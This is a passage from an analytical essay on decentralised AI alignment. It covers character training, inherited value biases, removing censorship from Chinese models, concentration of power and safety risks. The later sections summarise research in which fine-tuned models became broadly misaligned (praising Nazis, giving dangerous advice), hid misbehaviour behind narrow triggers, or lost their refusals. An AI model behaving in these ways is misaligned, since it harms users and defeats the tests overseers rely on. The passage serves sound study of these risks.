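*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly. The researchers used LoRA to give each of three small open-weight models 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B (the last number is the model's weights in billions). All three had already been through their developers' post-training, so each new character had to displace an existing one.

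For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements. The humorous character, for example, isn't afraid to tease people gently. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, answered a set of requests in character, with these statements in its prompt. The small model answered the same requests without them. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the small model to favour the in-character answers over its own.

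In the next stage, the small model produced its own training data. It wrote 10,000 answers to ten prompts about itself, including one that asked for a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training on these 12,000 transcripts was meant to fill in details of the character that ten statements can't cover.

Maiya and colleagues measured the result from the models' behaviour rather than their descriptions of themselves. They offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary request, and GLM-4.5-Air judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such judgements they calculated an Elo score for each trait. Training raised the scores of the traits they wanted and lowered those of opposing traits, although the statements described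 only desired behaviour. It also made the three developers' models more alike. The average correlation between their trait rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character.

The researchers then tried to make the models drop their characters. They repeated 500 requests with added instructions to stop role-playing and answer naturally, and trained a classifier to recognise which of the 11 characters each answer came from. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The fine-tuned models stayed in character most reliably on average. Steering, which adds a trait's pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs, worked much better than prompting for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen.

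Another test began each conversation with an answer from the original, untrained model. The trained model then had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more." A score of 1 means the classifier always recognised the intended character. Models from the first stage of training scored between 0.66 and 0.84, and those that had also trained on their own transcripts scored between 0.86 and 0.95.

These results support the premise in one respect, because a trained character withstands pressure better than a prompted one. But the characters originally came from prompting alone. GLM-4.5-Air, with no change to its own weights, played all 11 well enough to train three other models. The quality of a prompted character also depends on the model. When GLM-4.5-Air judged which answers were more coherent, it chose the trained model over the prompted one 89 per cent of the time for Llama and 93 per cent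 for Qwen, but only 56.5 per cent for Gemma.

Much of the evidence is also about voice. Maiya and colleagues say their method changes manner more than content. In their example, a user asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama refuses, and so do the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions, each in its own tone. The malicious character shows that training can change content as well. The statements defining that character called for plausible but misleading advice, and Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 45.9 to 34.1 per cent.

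The benign characters had less effect on ability, but more than the claim of little or none suggests. Qwen's score on the same test fell from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent after it was trained to put humanity's flourishing first. An owner who trains a model to be kind should check that its answers are still accurate.

A firm character also gives users less control. If the credit union trains its assistant to ask which relatives are contributing, a member who finds the question intrusive may not be able to make the assistant stop asking. She would have a better chance if the credit union had only put the instruction in a prompt.

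### What the base model leaves behind

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such leanings in reward models. Developers build these from existing language models and use them to score outputs in preference training.

The researchers asked ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word and word-piece in their vocabulary as an answer. About four of the ten highest-scoring answers were about relationships, both for models built on Meta's Llama and for those built on Google's Gemma. The Llama models also scored words about freedom and opportunity highly, but none of these words were in the Gemma models' top ten. An earlier study by the same group compared two reward models that one developer had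 trained on the same choices. The model built on Llama gave its highest score to "Freedom", while the one built on Gemma gave its highest to "Love".

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models themselves. For each word they calculated

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p),

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word as its answer and q is the probability that Llama gives it. A word with a probability of 10 per cent in Gemma and 50 per cent in Llama scores 0.3 × 1.61, or about 0.48. Words that neither model would use score almost nothing, however different their tiny probabilities are. "Freedom" had the highest score of all, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap tended to widen as the models got larger. Versions of the models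 that had only been through pretraining already showed the same split between achievement and relationships.

More preference data reduced the difference. The researchers trained their own reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 choices, and Llama and Gemma came close together only at roughly 100,000. Both still differed from Qwen, which leaned towards relationships more strongly than Gemma did. If a counsellor at the credit union needed a minute for each choice, 100,000 of them would take nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

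One-word answers are very different from advice about a loan, though, and the researchers trained only small models with LoRA. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which studied longer answers, attributes more influence to fine-tuning. Its researchers asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

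Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, neutrality hardly changed and support rose by 15 points. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

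Preference training afterwards usually had less effect. On the three topics that Bhatia and colleagues report in detail, the largest change was a 27-point rise in support on climate questions, and most changes were much smaller. The main reason was that the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset tend to express the same values. When the researchers made pairs that differed in values, preference training could reshape the model's stance. An owner who wants a model to adopt a different value should therefore write answers that express it, or make sure that the rejected answers don't.

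The two studies are compatible. Fine-tuning can easily determine what a model tells people on subjects that its examples cover, even incidentally, but it has less effect on leanings that the examples never bring out. The counsellors' answers may well determine how the assistant talks about weddings and funerals. But if a member asks whether to leave a secure job and start a business, a leaning towards freedom inherited from the base model could still influence the reply.

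### Values from the start of pretraining

The experiments with Synthetic Persona Pretraining tested how hard such inherited values are to change. Minder and colleagues trained some models on moral reflections from the start of pretraining, then tried several ways to remove the resulting values.

The researchers first varied the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60 per cent. This made little difference to how the models resolved moral dilemmas, and the models with early reflections did better at every setting. They also cancelled the internal direction that controls refusals. All the models then became easy to talk into giving harmful answers, but those with early reflections still followed the principles best and took the risky option least often. It seems easier to change whether a model refuses a request than which value it prefers when two conflict.

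Ordinary fine-tuning did weaken those preferences. After training on 60,000 educational examples from a chemistry collection, every model followed the principles less well, though the ones with early reflections still followed them better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 examples from the original post-training recovered most of the loss. An owner who wants to teach a model a new subject without changing its values therefore needs some of the developer's old training examples, or a good substitute.

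The early reflections in pretraining had a lasting effect, but its size depended on post-training. They led to safer choices in dilemmas when the post-training examples expressed the same character, but most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers used ordinary answers to the same requests. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain principles. The model with early reflections still cited those principles about a fifth as often as it had with the full set of examples, while a model without reflections never did.

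Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training decides which character an assistant takes on but can't install values that the model didn't learn in pretraining. They tested only two small sizes of model and one list of principles, which is little evidence for so broad a claim, although *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites several other studies in which early intervention gave more robust results. Even if the claim is right, it may not limit most owners much. The web contains plenty of writing by people who regard a daughter's wedding as an obligation, so a base model has probably learned that outlook and fine-tuning only has to elicit it. The limit would matter more to a community whose values seldom appear in writing. Branwen similarly complains that training data leaves out the moral vocabulary of most of the world's people.

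### Removing censorship from Chinese models

Some new owners have tried to remove political censorship that a model's developer put in on purpose. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in 2025. In the company's own app, separate filters interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that the model also learned in training to avoid these subjects, so downloading the weights removes the filters but leaves the learned censorship in place.

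Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to train the censorship out of R1. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the company identified about 300 censored topics and compiled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It retrained R1 on this material and released the result as R1 1776. On the model's page (*R1 1776*), Perplexity presents the model as free of Communist Party censorship. It also describes a test with more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers.

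*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) audited a version of the model with 70 billion weights. That version discussed the censored topics at full precision, but a compressed copy that stored each weight in 8 bits again refused topics sensitive to the Communist Party. Many owners compress models this way to run them on cheaper hardware.

Rounding may explain the relapse, though the audit doesn't establish the cause. Compression rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of numbers. If those numbers are 0.01 apart and fine-tuning has moved a weight from 0.501 to 0.504, both round to 0.50 and the change is lost. Whatever the cause, an owner needs to test the exact version that people will use.

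*中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, describes two newer attempts, both from October 2026, in which the companies that published the altered models also reported large reductions in censorship. Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B and asked both versions 113 sensitive political questions in Chinese. An AI judge found censorship in 98 of the original model's answers and 4 of the edited model's. Hirundo retrained a Qwen coding model and reduced the share of censored or slanted answers from 46.6 to 4.0 per cent on its own set of 500 questions.

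Hirundo also found that the original model wrote less secure code for some customers than for others. When the prompt named an American defence contractor as the customer, 70 per cent of the web applications it wrote were open to a known attack, compared with 59 per cent for a Chinese defence contractor. An owner who had asked the model only about politics would have missed this problem. Hirundo had picked the programming task with the clearest gaps out of eleven, so the typical effect is probably smaller, and it couldn't tell whether anyone had intended the effect. After retraining, the gaps it had first measured were no longer statistically detectable, but one difference remained between applications for the American contractor and those for a neutral customer.

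Political censorship may be one of the easier things to remove, because developers seem to add it late in training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5 and found that their internal activity differed sharply on topics sensitive in China. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed no such difference. A study of seven pairs of models, summarised in PulseAugur's *LLM geopolitical bias stems from post-training, not data, study finds*, offers similar evidence. Six of the seven favoured their developer's region after post-training.

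Slant also varies between Chinese models, which suggests that it depends on developers' choices as well as on Chinese training text. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) found that GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that when the claims involved were critical of China, DeepSeek's V4 Flash carried out requests less often by 78 percentage points and its V4 Pro by 55.

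Censored models often still know the facts they withhold, so an owner only has to retrain them to share those facts. A leaning that comes from the whole body of pretraining text isn't confined to particular topics, so an owner has no list of 300 topics to work through.

### What each method costs an owner

A prompt costs almost nothing. The credit union can write one in an afternoon, pay to process a few hundred extra words in each conversation, and move the prompt to a better model whenever one appears. A capable model can take on a detailed character from ten sentences, so Thinking Machines is wrong to treat prompts as merely superficial. A prompt may be all the credit union needs for members who ask ordinary questions, but it can't reliably keep the character in place when someone tries to remove it.

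Fine-tuning makes a character firmer and can teach judgements that nobody has managed to state as rules. The computing is cheap, as the $426 demonstration by Thinking Machines suggests. The examples cost more, since at ten minutes each, 3,000 answers would take the counsellors 500 hours to write. The method of Maiya and colleagues needs only ten statements and some sample requests for each, but another company's model then writes most of the training data and may pass on its own traits. An add-on fits only the model it was trained with, because the numbers in BA are corrections to one specific W. The credit union can reuse its examples when it changes base model, but it has to repeat the training and the tests.

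Continual training costs even more. Branwen advises designers of a guardian angel to plan for more than $1,000 a month per person. He estimates that a model that learns from everything it processes needs at least three times as much computation as one that doesn't, because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as producing the output.

Pretraining changes leanings that fine-tuning may leave unchanged, but few owners could afford it. Minder and colleagues used 500 billion tokens to pretrain a model with 3 billion weights. If the counsellors' 3,000 answers averaged 500 tokens, fine-tuning the same model on them once would use 1.5 million tokens, so pretraining it would take over 300,000 times as much computing. The moral reflections made up about half a per cent of the pretraining text. An owner could supply that much, but would have to persuade whoever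 pretrains the base model to include it.

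## Who holds power when owners customise AI

An owner who needs help from the maker of a base model still depends on that maker. This may not bother a credit union that only wants advice suited to its town, but it matters for Thinking Machines' second premise. The premise is that if enough separate owners set AI's values, nobody can take control of them all. Whether that is true depends on who the owners are and how many suppliers they have.

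### The danger of capture

Thinking Machines warns that any single place that sets the values of AI, "however well run, becomes a locus of power to be captured". A government might order a lab to rewrite its specification, or a new controlling shareholder might replace the staff who write it. Few users could tell that the same app now served somebody else's interests.

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes a slower process that doesn't require bad intent. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, was writing about a decision that Anthropic had made and then reversed. He objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it. In his view, "good intentions are not a governance system", and a lab that controls access to the best models can start to see itself as governing the technology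 as well as building it.

Having more owners doesn't in itself make capture rarer. Suppose that whoever sets a system's values has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling under the control of someone who abuses it. If one lab serves a million people, all of them suffer about once a century, an average of 10,000 people a year. If 1,000 owners serve 1,000 people each, a year with no capture happens only about once in 23,000 years. On average, ten owners are captured each year, so the average number of people who suffer is still 10,000.

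Dividing control of AI among many owners improves the worst case. If ten owners out of a thousand go bad, the other 990 can take in the people who leave, and their staff can help expose what happened. Nobody of similar strength would be left to do this if the only lab went bad. That is a good reason to prefer many small failures to one total failure, but it assumes that owners fail independently. A law that bound all 1,000 owners, or a flaw in a base model they shared, would make them all fail at once.

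In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine warn that people who lost power might not regain it if those in power no longer needed their work. They compare a future run on AI with countries that live off oil, where rulers can often neglect the population because their money comes from oil. If AI did most of the valuable work, rulers and companies everywhere could live off AI and neglect people in the same way. Thinking Machines adds that those who held this kind of power would care mainly about keeping it.

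The comparison with oil also suggests a limit to the argument, because rulers have reasons to look after people besides needing their labour. After Norway found large oil fields in 1969, its government kept looking after Norwegians, who already had elections, courts and a free press to hold it to account. Governments also try to please pensioners, who do little paid work but vote. But these other reasons may depend on labour too. A government that ignored an election today would need police and officials to go along with it, and AI could reduce that need.

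Power is still spread out enough that further concentration would be a loss. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that although almost 6 billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

Decentralised alignment addresses only part of this danger. It changes who chooses an AI system's values, but the intelligence curse depends on whether those with power still need other people. A thousand companies that did not need staff would have no more reason than one to look after people, unless ordinary people were among their owners.

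Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, worries that power could become concentrated without anybody planning it. In *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, he recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted small, cheap computers that could free people from companies such as IBM and their large, expensive machines. The hobbyists' movement led to the Apple II. AI is moving the other way, because models improve with more computing power and only a few parties can afford the largest models. Those few may end up with all the wealth the models produce. Competition in business and war will also tempt people to hand more control to the AI itself.

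Barak thinks concentration of power could be the "default path" but not an inevitable one. He would rather trust checks and balances than the good character of any person or AI. He also doubts that people can reach a decentralised future by centralised means, since bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian rule. This is a good argument against letting one party win, but strong competition law and several rival labs might also prevent that, without owners having to train their own weights.

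### Altman and Zuckerberg on sharing control

Some of the people with the most to lose from spreading control of AI have spoken in favour of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcaster in August 2026 that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quotes him as saying "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also rejects a future in which a few institutions hold most of AI's capability and most of the gains.

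OpenAI lets other people change less. In 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can retrain. Its most powerful models remain closed, and it is ending the self-service system that let customers fine-tune some of the others. According to OpenAI's schedule, the system closed to organisations that had never used it on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned model stops working when the model it is based on is shut down, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January. If the credit union fine-tuned GPT-4.1 at New Year, it would have its assistant for two weeks, unless OpenAI agreed to reserve computers for it. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money and computing spent on a custom model would be wasted.

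Altman seems to mean that society should steer the direction of AI. A company can consult the public about a single specification without giving up its weights, so his position isn't hypocritical. But it differs from decentralised alignment, because OpenAI would still decide which of the public's views to adopt.

Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, comes much closer to Thinking Machines' position. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), he argues that humanity "is not a monoculture", so any single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would have to favour some people's values over others'. He wants each person's agent to share that person's goals, not the company's, within legal and safety limits. He also wants several labs to build models that have different values and can check each other. He suggests that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer,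 that person would have an unfair advantage even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

That works for disputes between customers. A tenant and her landlord might both be happy with Meta's lawyer, but the tenant would probably want a different one if she were suing Meta.

Zuckerberg has gone further than Altman in giving models away. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would release those of a version of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. By November, Thinking Machines was comparing its latest model with one called Muse Spark Open, so Meta appears to have kept its promise. People can download and alter Muse Glimmer, although The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* notes that they don't get everything that went into making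 it.

But Zuckerberg expects most people to use a personal agent supplied by Meta rather than train their own model. Axios adds that Meta's current policies let it train on nearly every conversation with Meta AI, though the company has introduced an incognito mode and promises a fully private one for future agents. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that "access is not power". Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future supports open-source AI. But he told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed, even fully open ones. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* argues that Zuckerberg's policy proposals suit Meta's commercial interests and give voters little say. It cites Meta's $50 billion data centre in Louisiana,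 where nobody held a public meeting about the project until state officials unveiled the deal.

Zuckerberg also accepts a difficulty for his own theory, which is that an AI able to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of the same computers. Suppose such a system ran on 2 per cent of the world's computing power and nobody else had the improvement. Its intelligence would equal 200 per cent of today's total, against 98 per cent for everyone else, so it would have about two-thirds of all the intelligence available. Meta answers that the leading labs and cloud companies should together devote a large majority of their intelligence to people's own goals. That might work if they also shared the improvement, but billions of personal agents would then depend on a few companies keeping their word.

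### An employer, a state and a church

Thinking Machines complains that a model shaped in one place encodes "the values of its owner, not the individual users it serves". The same is true of a model that an employer trains for its staff. Thinking Machines explains that on Tinker, its training service, each customer's administrators control who can train models. Most people who talk to the finished model will never be able to train it.

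In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that serves them badly by leaving it (exit) or by complaining and trying to change it (voice). An AI's owner has the most power over users who can do neither.

A home-care company might train an assistant on its managers' past decisions. If a client has just learned that his sister has died, his carer might ask the assistant whether she can stay another half hour. The assistant would tell her to phone his family and go to her next visit, because that is what the managers usually decided. She could ask ChatGPT on her own phone and might get a kinder answer, but ChatGPT can't change the rota. She would have to resign to escape the managers' values, which is hard to do if no one else in town is hiring. Her best hope is to persuade a manager or get help from a union.

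A benefits office is harder to leave. If it trains its system to treat missing documents as a sign of fraud, a claimant can't take her claim to a rival office. She can leave only by giving up the money or moving abroad. She can still vote and appeal, and an elected government has a better claim than any lab to set values on the public's behalf. But training the value into the model's weights makes an appeal harder, because a court can't read it there as it could read a written rule, and would need someone to run hundreds of test cases to find it.

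A church that trains an assistant on its own teaching comes closest to what Thinking Machines hopes for. A parishioner who asks about leaving an unhappy marriage will get an answer shaped by beliefs she probably shares, and if she dislikes it she can ask another assistant. Leaving the church would be harder if her family and friends all belong to it. Her son attends the church's school and uses the same assistant for homework, but he didn't choose the church or the school.

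In these cases the users' freedom depends mainly on how easily they can go elsewhere, and having more owners doesn't necessarily make that easier. It can even remove a protection. Anthropic's constitution, for example, forbids businesses to use Claude against their users. If the care company trains an open-weight model instead, control passes from Anthropic to the company, and the carer loses that protection unless the company chooses to keep it or the law requires it.

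The credit union is in a better position because its members own it and elect its board. The woman with a wedding to pay for has one vote among many on who controls the assistant. She has more say than the carer, but less than she would have with a guardian angel trained to imitate her alone.

### The Inkling models

Owners have suppliers of their own, such as Thinking Machines. Its first model, Inkling, is a very strong case for independent ownership. Thinking Machines pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token. The programmer Simon Willison points out that it comes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell copies. An independent operator has already posted a copy of Thinking Machines' files with no added restrictions, so deleting the originals wouldn't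 make the model disappear.

But Inkling also depends on other companies. Axios reported that Thinking Machines trained it on hardware from Nvidia, which is also an investor, and that the final phase of training used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An American owner who chooses Inkling to avoid Chinese models may therefore still get some of their behaviour. At two bytes per weight, the model needs nearly two terabytes of memory, so most owners would have to rent computers to run it.

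Thinking Machines followed Inkling on 30 July with Inkling-Small, a model of 276 billion weights, which it also released. *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains that the company trained an earlier version of the model partly with Inkling as the teacher. Less than three weeks before, the company had published an essay criticising the big labs for training each new model on the outputs of an earlier one. The method is cheap and effective, so suppliers of open models have the same reasons to use it as everyone else.

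The next model showed how much control a supplier has before it releases the weights. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model with 594 billion weights on 5 November. At first, customers could fine-tune it on Tinker but couldn't download it or the versions they had trained. The company planned to release everything under Apache 2.0 the following week, once outsiders had finished testing its safety. There may be good reasons for such a delay, but until it ended, customers depended on Thinking Machines for access to their own versions, and the company decided when they could own them.

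Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model scored 31 on the firm's general index of ability, the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. It is still some way behind the best closed models. In Thinking Machines' own test of 69 difficult programming tasks, it solved 54 on average, against 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Open models in general are closer to the leaders than this result may suggest. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* cites an estimate from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that open models trail closed ones by two to five months at a tenth of the cost.

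### Building on Chinese models

Many of the best open models are Chinese. Thinking Machines lists eight base model families that Tinker has offered since its launch, and four of them (Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek) are Chinese.

The American government could restrict access to foreign open models to reduce this dependence. Meta opposes that, although Chinese models compete with its own. Zuckerberg argues that cutting people off from the leading open models would give them worse AI and centralise control. He would instead remove obstacles for American developers, including limits on training data. Meta would benefit from that, but he is right that a ban would reduce the number of suppliers.

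A standard measure of concentration makes it possible to see by how much. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which takes half its name from the same Albert Hirschman, is the sum of the squares of every supplier's share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index equals the chance that two customers picked at random have the same supplier. In an invented market where 1,000 owners serve equal numbers of people, each has a share of 0.001, so the index is 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001. If 60 per cent of these owners built on one base model, 30 per cent on a second and 10 per cent on a third, the index for base models would be 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same figure, which is 1,000 for the owners and about 2.2 for the base models. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, any market above 0.18 is highly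 concentrated.

If a government barred the largest of the three base models and its users split between the other two in proportion to their existing shares, those shares would become 75 and 25 per cent and the index would rise to about 0.63. The owners would depend less on a foreign supplier but more on the two remaining suppliers, at least until somebody built a replacement.

### After the download

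These figures overstate the power of a base model's maker, because nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. If the company behind the most popular base model went bankrupt or was taken over by a hostile government, the 600 systems built on it would still work as before. A customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, however, can lose their model when OpenAI closes it, as will happen with GPT-4.1 in January. The index of 0.46 measures how concentrated the owners' choices of model were, and is a poor guide to who can interfere with their systems now.

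Downloading a model prevents other companies from switching it off only if the owner runs it on its own computers. If a credit union rents computers to run its assistant, the hosting company can switch the assistant off at any time, even though that company had no part in setting the assistant's values. Downloading also doesn't protect the owner against anything already in the weights, such as the base model's leanings or a tendency to write less secure code for some customers.

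Downloaded weights also become outdated. An owner who starts five months behind the leading labs and gets no new open models for two years will end up 29 months behind. The assistant would still treat a wedding as the credit union wanted, but members might well take their harder questions elsewhere. Suppliers therefore regain some power with each new release, because they can attach a stricter licence, keep the weights closed or train the model to behave differently.

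Supporters of decentralised alignment can answer that owners need only a few independent suppliers. If one doesn't release its next model openly, owners can move to another, and this competition limits the terms any supplier can impose. Most industries with few suppliers cope this way, and open models from eight families are a reasonable start. An owner's old add-on won't fit the new model, but moving is practical for an owner who has kept the training examples and tests.

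But suppliers are independent only if nobody can put pressure on several of them at once. In the invented market, suppose the first and third base models come from the same country. Its government could then pressure the makers of the models used by 70 per cent of owners, and the index by country would be 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If all the suppliers also share a chip-maker, the index for chips is 1, however many base models there are.

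*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a survey by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, identifies similar bottlenecks. Drawing on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, they conclude that chip manufacturing and the training of the most advanced models remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and don't depend on matching the leading labs. The centre exists to promote decentralisation, and builders of the systems wrote the three case studies, so the survey is better evidence that alternatives work than that many people will choose them.

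Working alternatives may be enough for the credit union. It needs a model that can discuss an £8,000 loan sensibly, and one it downloaded in 2026 could still do that in 2031. A newspaper or an opposition party that had to defend itself against the owner of the most advanced AI would need a model much closer to the leading ones, and would still depend on the few companies able to train them.

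## Safety when owners can reshape a model

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, and its owner can keep changing its values. This protects a newspaper if its supplier turns hostile, but it protects a fraudster just as well. The strongest objection to decentralised alignment is that anyone who can train good values into a model can also train bad ones, on purpose or by accident.

### Bad values by accident

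The best-known accident happened in a laboratory experiment reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for these holes, and the assistant didn't mention them. When the researchers then asked the model about unrelated things, such as how to make quick money, some of its answers praised Nazis and others gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance, which give a fairer estimate.

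A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in areas the training didn't cover, an effect researchers named emergent misalignment.

Two comparison models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, did not seem to show the effect. This suggested that the cause was what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-4.1, trained on the educational examples, did misbehave when a question resembled the training requests. Other researchers think that the training strengthens a villainous character already present in the model, or that the cause is in the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that each explanation rests on different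 models, data and methods, so nobody can yet choose between them.

The effect is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, with two runs of each. The models were asked to finish neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it wrote about confronting the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 models became clearly worse in both runs. Both had more than 200 billion weights, so fine-tuning a model as large as Inkling may carry more risk.

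Schreiber and Goldstein also found an easy precaution, which is to stop training early. Their models learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere, so an owner could stop before the misbehaviour began. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the last well-behaved copy had learned at least 90 per cent of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75 and 87 per cent. But under adversarial prompts, one large model behaved much the same whether or not the researchers had stopped its training early. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found that none clearly led to better behaviour when they compared models that had learned the task equally well. Some of the benefit of stopping early may therefore come from teaching the model less.

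A clean test result may also mean that the test left out the questions that would reveal misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80 per cent of them normal and 20 per cent for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

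Two obvious repairs left the same kind of hidden problem. The first was to mix the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. This kept GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the usual questions below 0.4 per cent, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. But a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when given a system prompt to format its answers like code. The second repair was to train the model on good conversations after the insecure code, but 10,000 of them were not enough to remove the problem.

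This matters because few owners would recognise the bad examples in their own training data. Suppose a lender trains an assistant on the records of its most successful salespeople, and in a fifth of those records the salesperson talks a customer into a loan she can't afford. The lender sees these as good sales technique. If the result is like the one with fish recipes, a general safety test could find nothing wrong, and the assistant would misbehave mainly when somebody asked about debt. No experiment has tested this case, but researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice in several fields, including medicine and law.

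The percentages are rough. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which AI model judged them and how borderline scores were treated. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5 per cent after training on crude toilet humour. Those rates are close to Betley's 6 per cent, although the model and scoring differed, so part of the effect may come from unusual training data of any kind. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor features of the data made a large difference. For example, the length of the answers explained most of the improvement when a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

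### How exposed ordinary owners are

Nobody has measured how often ordinary customisation makes a model unsafe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a study of fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, but the researchers chose well-documented models of many kinds, including some whose makers had removed refusals on purpose. The share of unsafe models in that sample is therefore a poor guide to the share among customised models in general.

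Most owners are more likely to weaken a model's refusals than to make it malicious. Fine-tuning a model on a standard set of harmless instructions can make it more willing to help with harmful requests, according to research cited in *SafeTune* (2026). *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded safety. The effect can also be small. In one case from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), a model fine-tuned on the machine-written Alpaca tasks gave harmful answers 7.33 per cent of the time, up from 5.33 per cent. The AI system that audited the model attributed the increase to more detailed answers in grey areas, but the increase could also be due to chance unless the test was large.

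Good training answers seem to protect against the broader effect. For most of their misaligned models, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same requests but with good answers. These second models hardly changed on tests of eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery.

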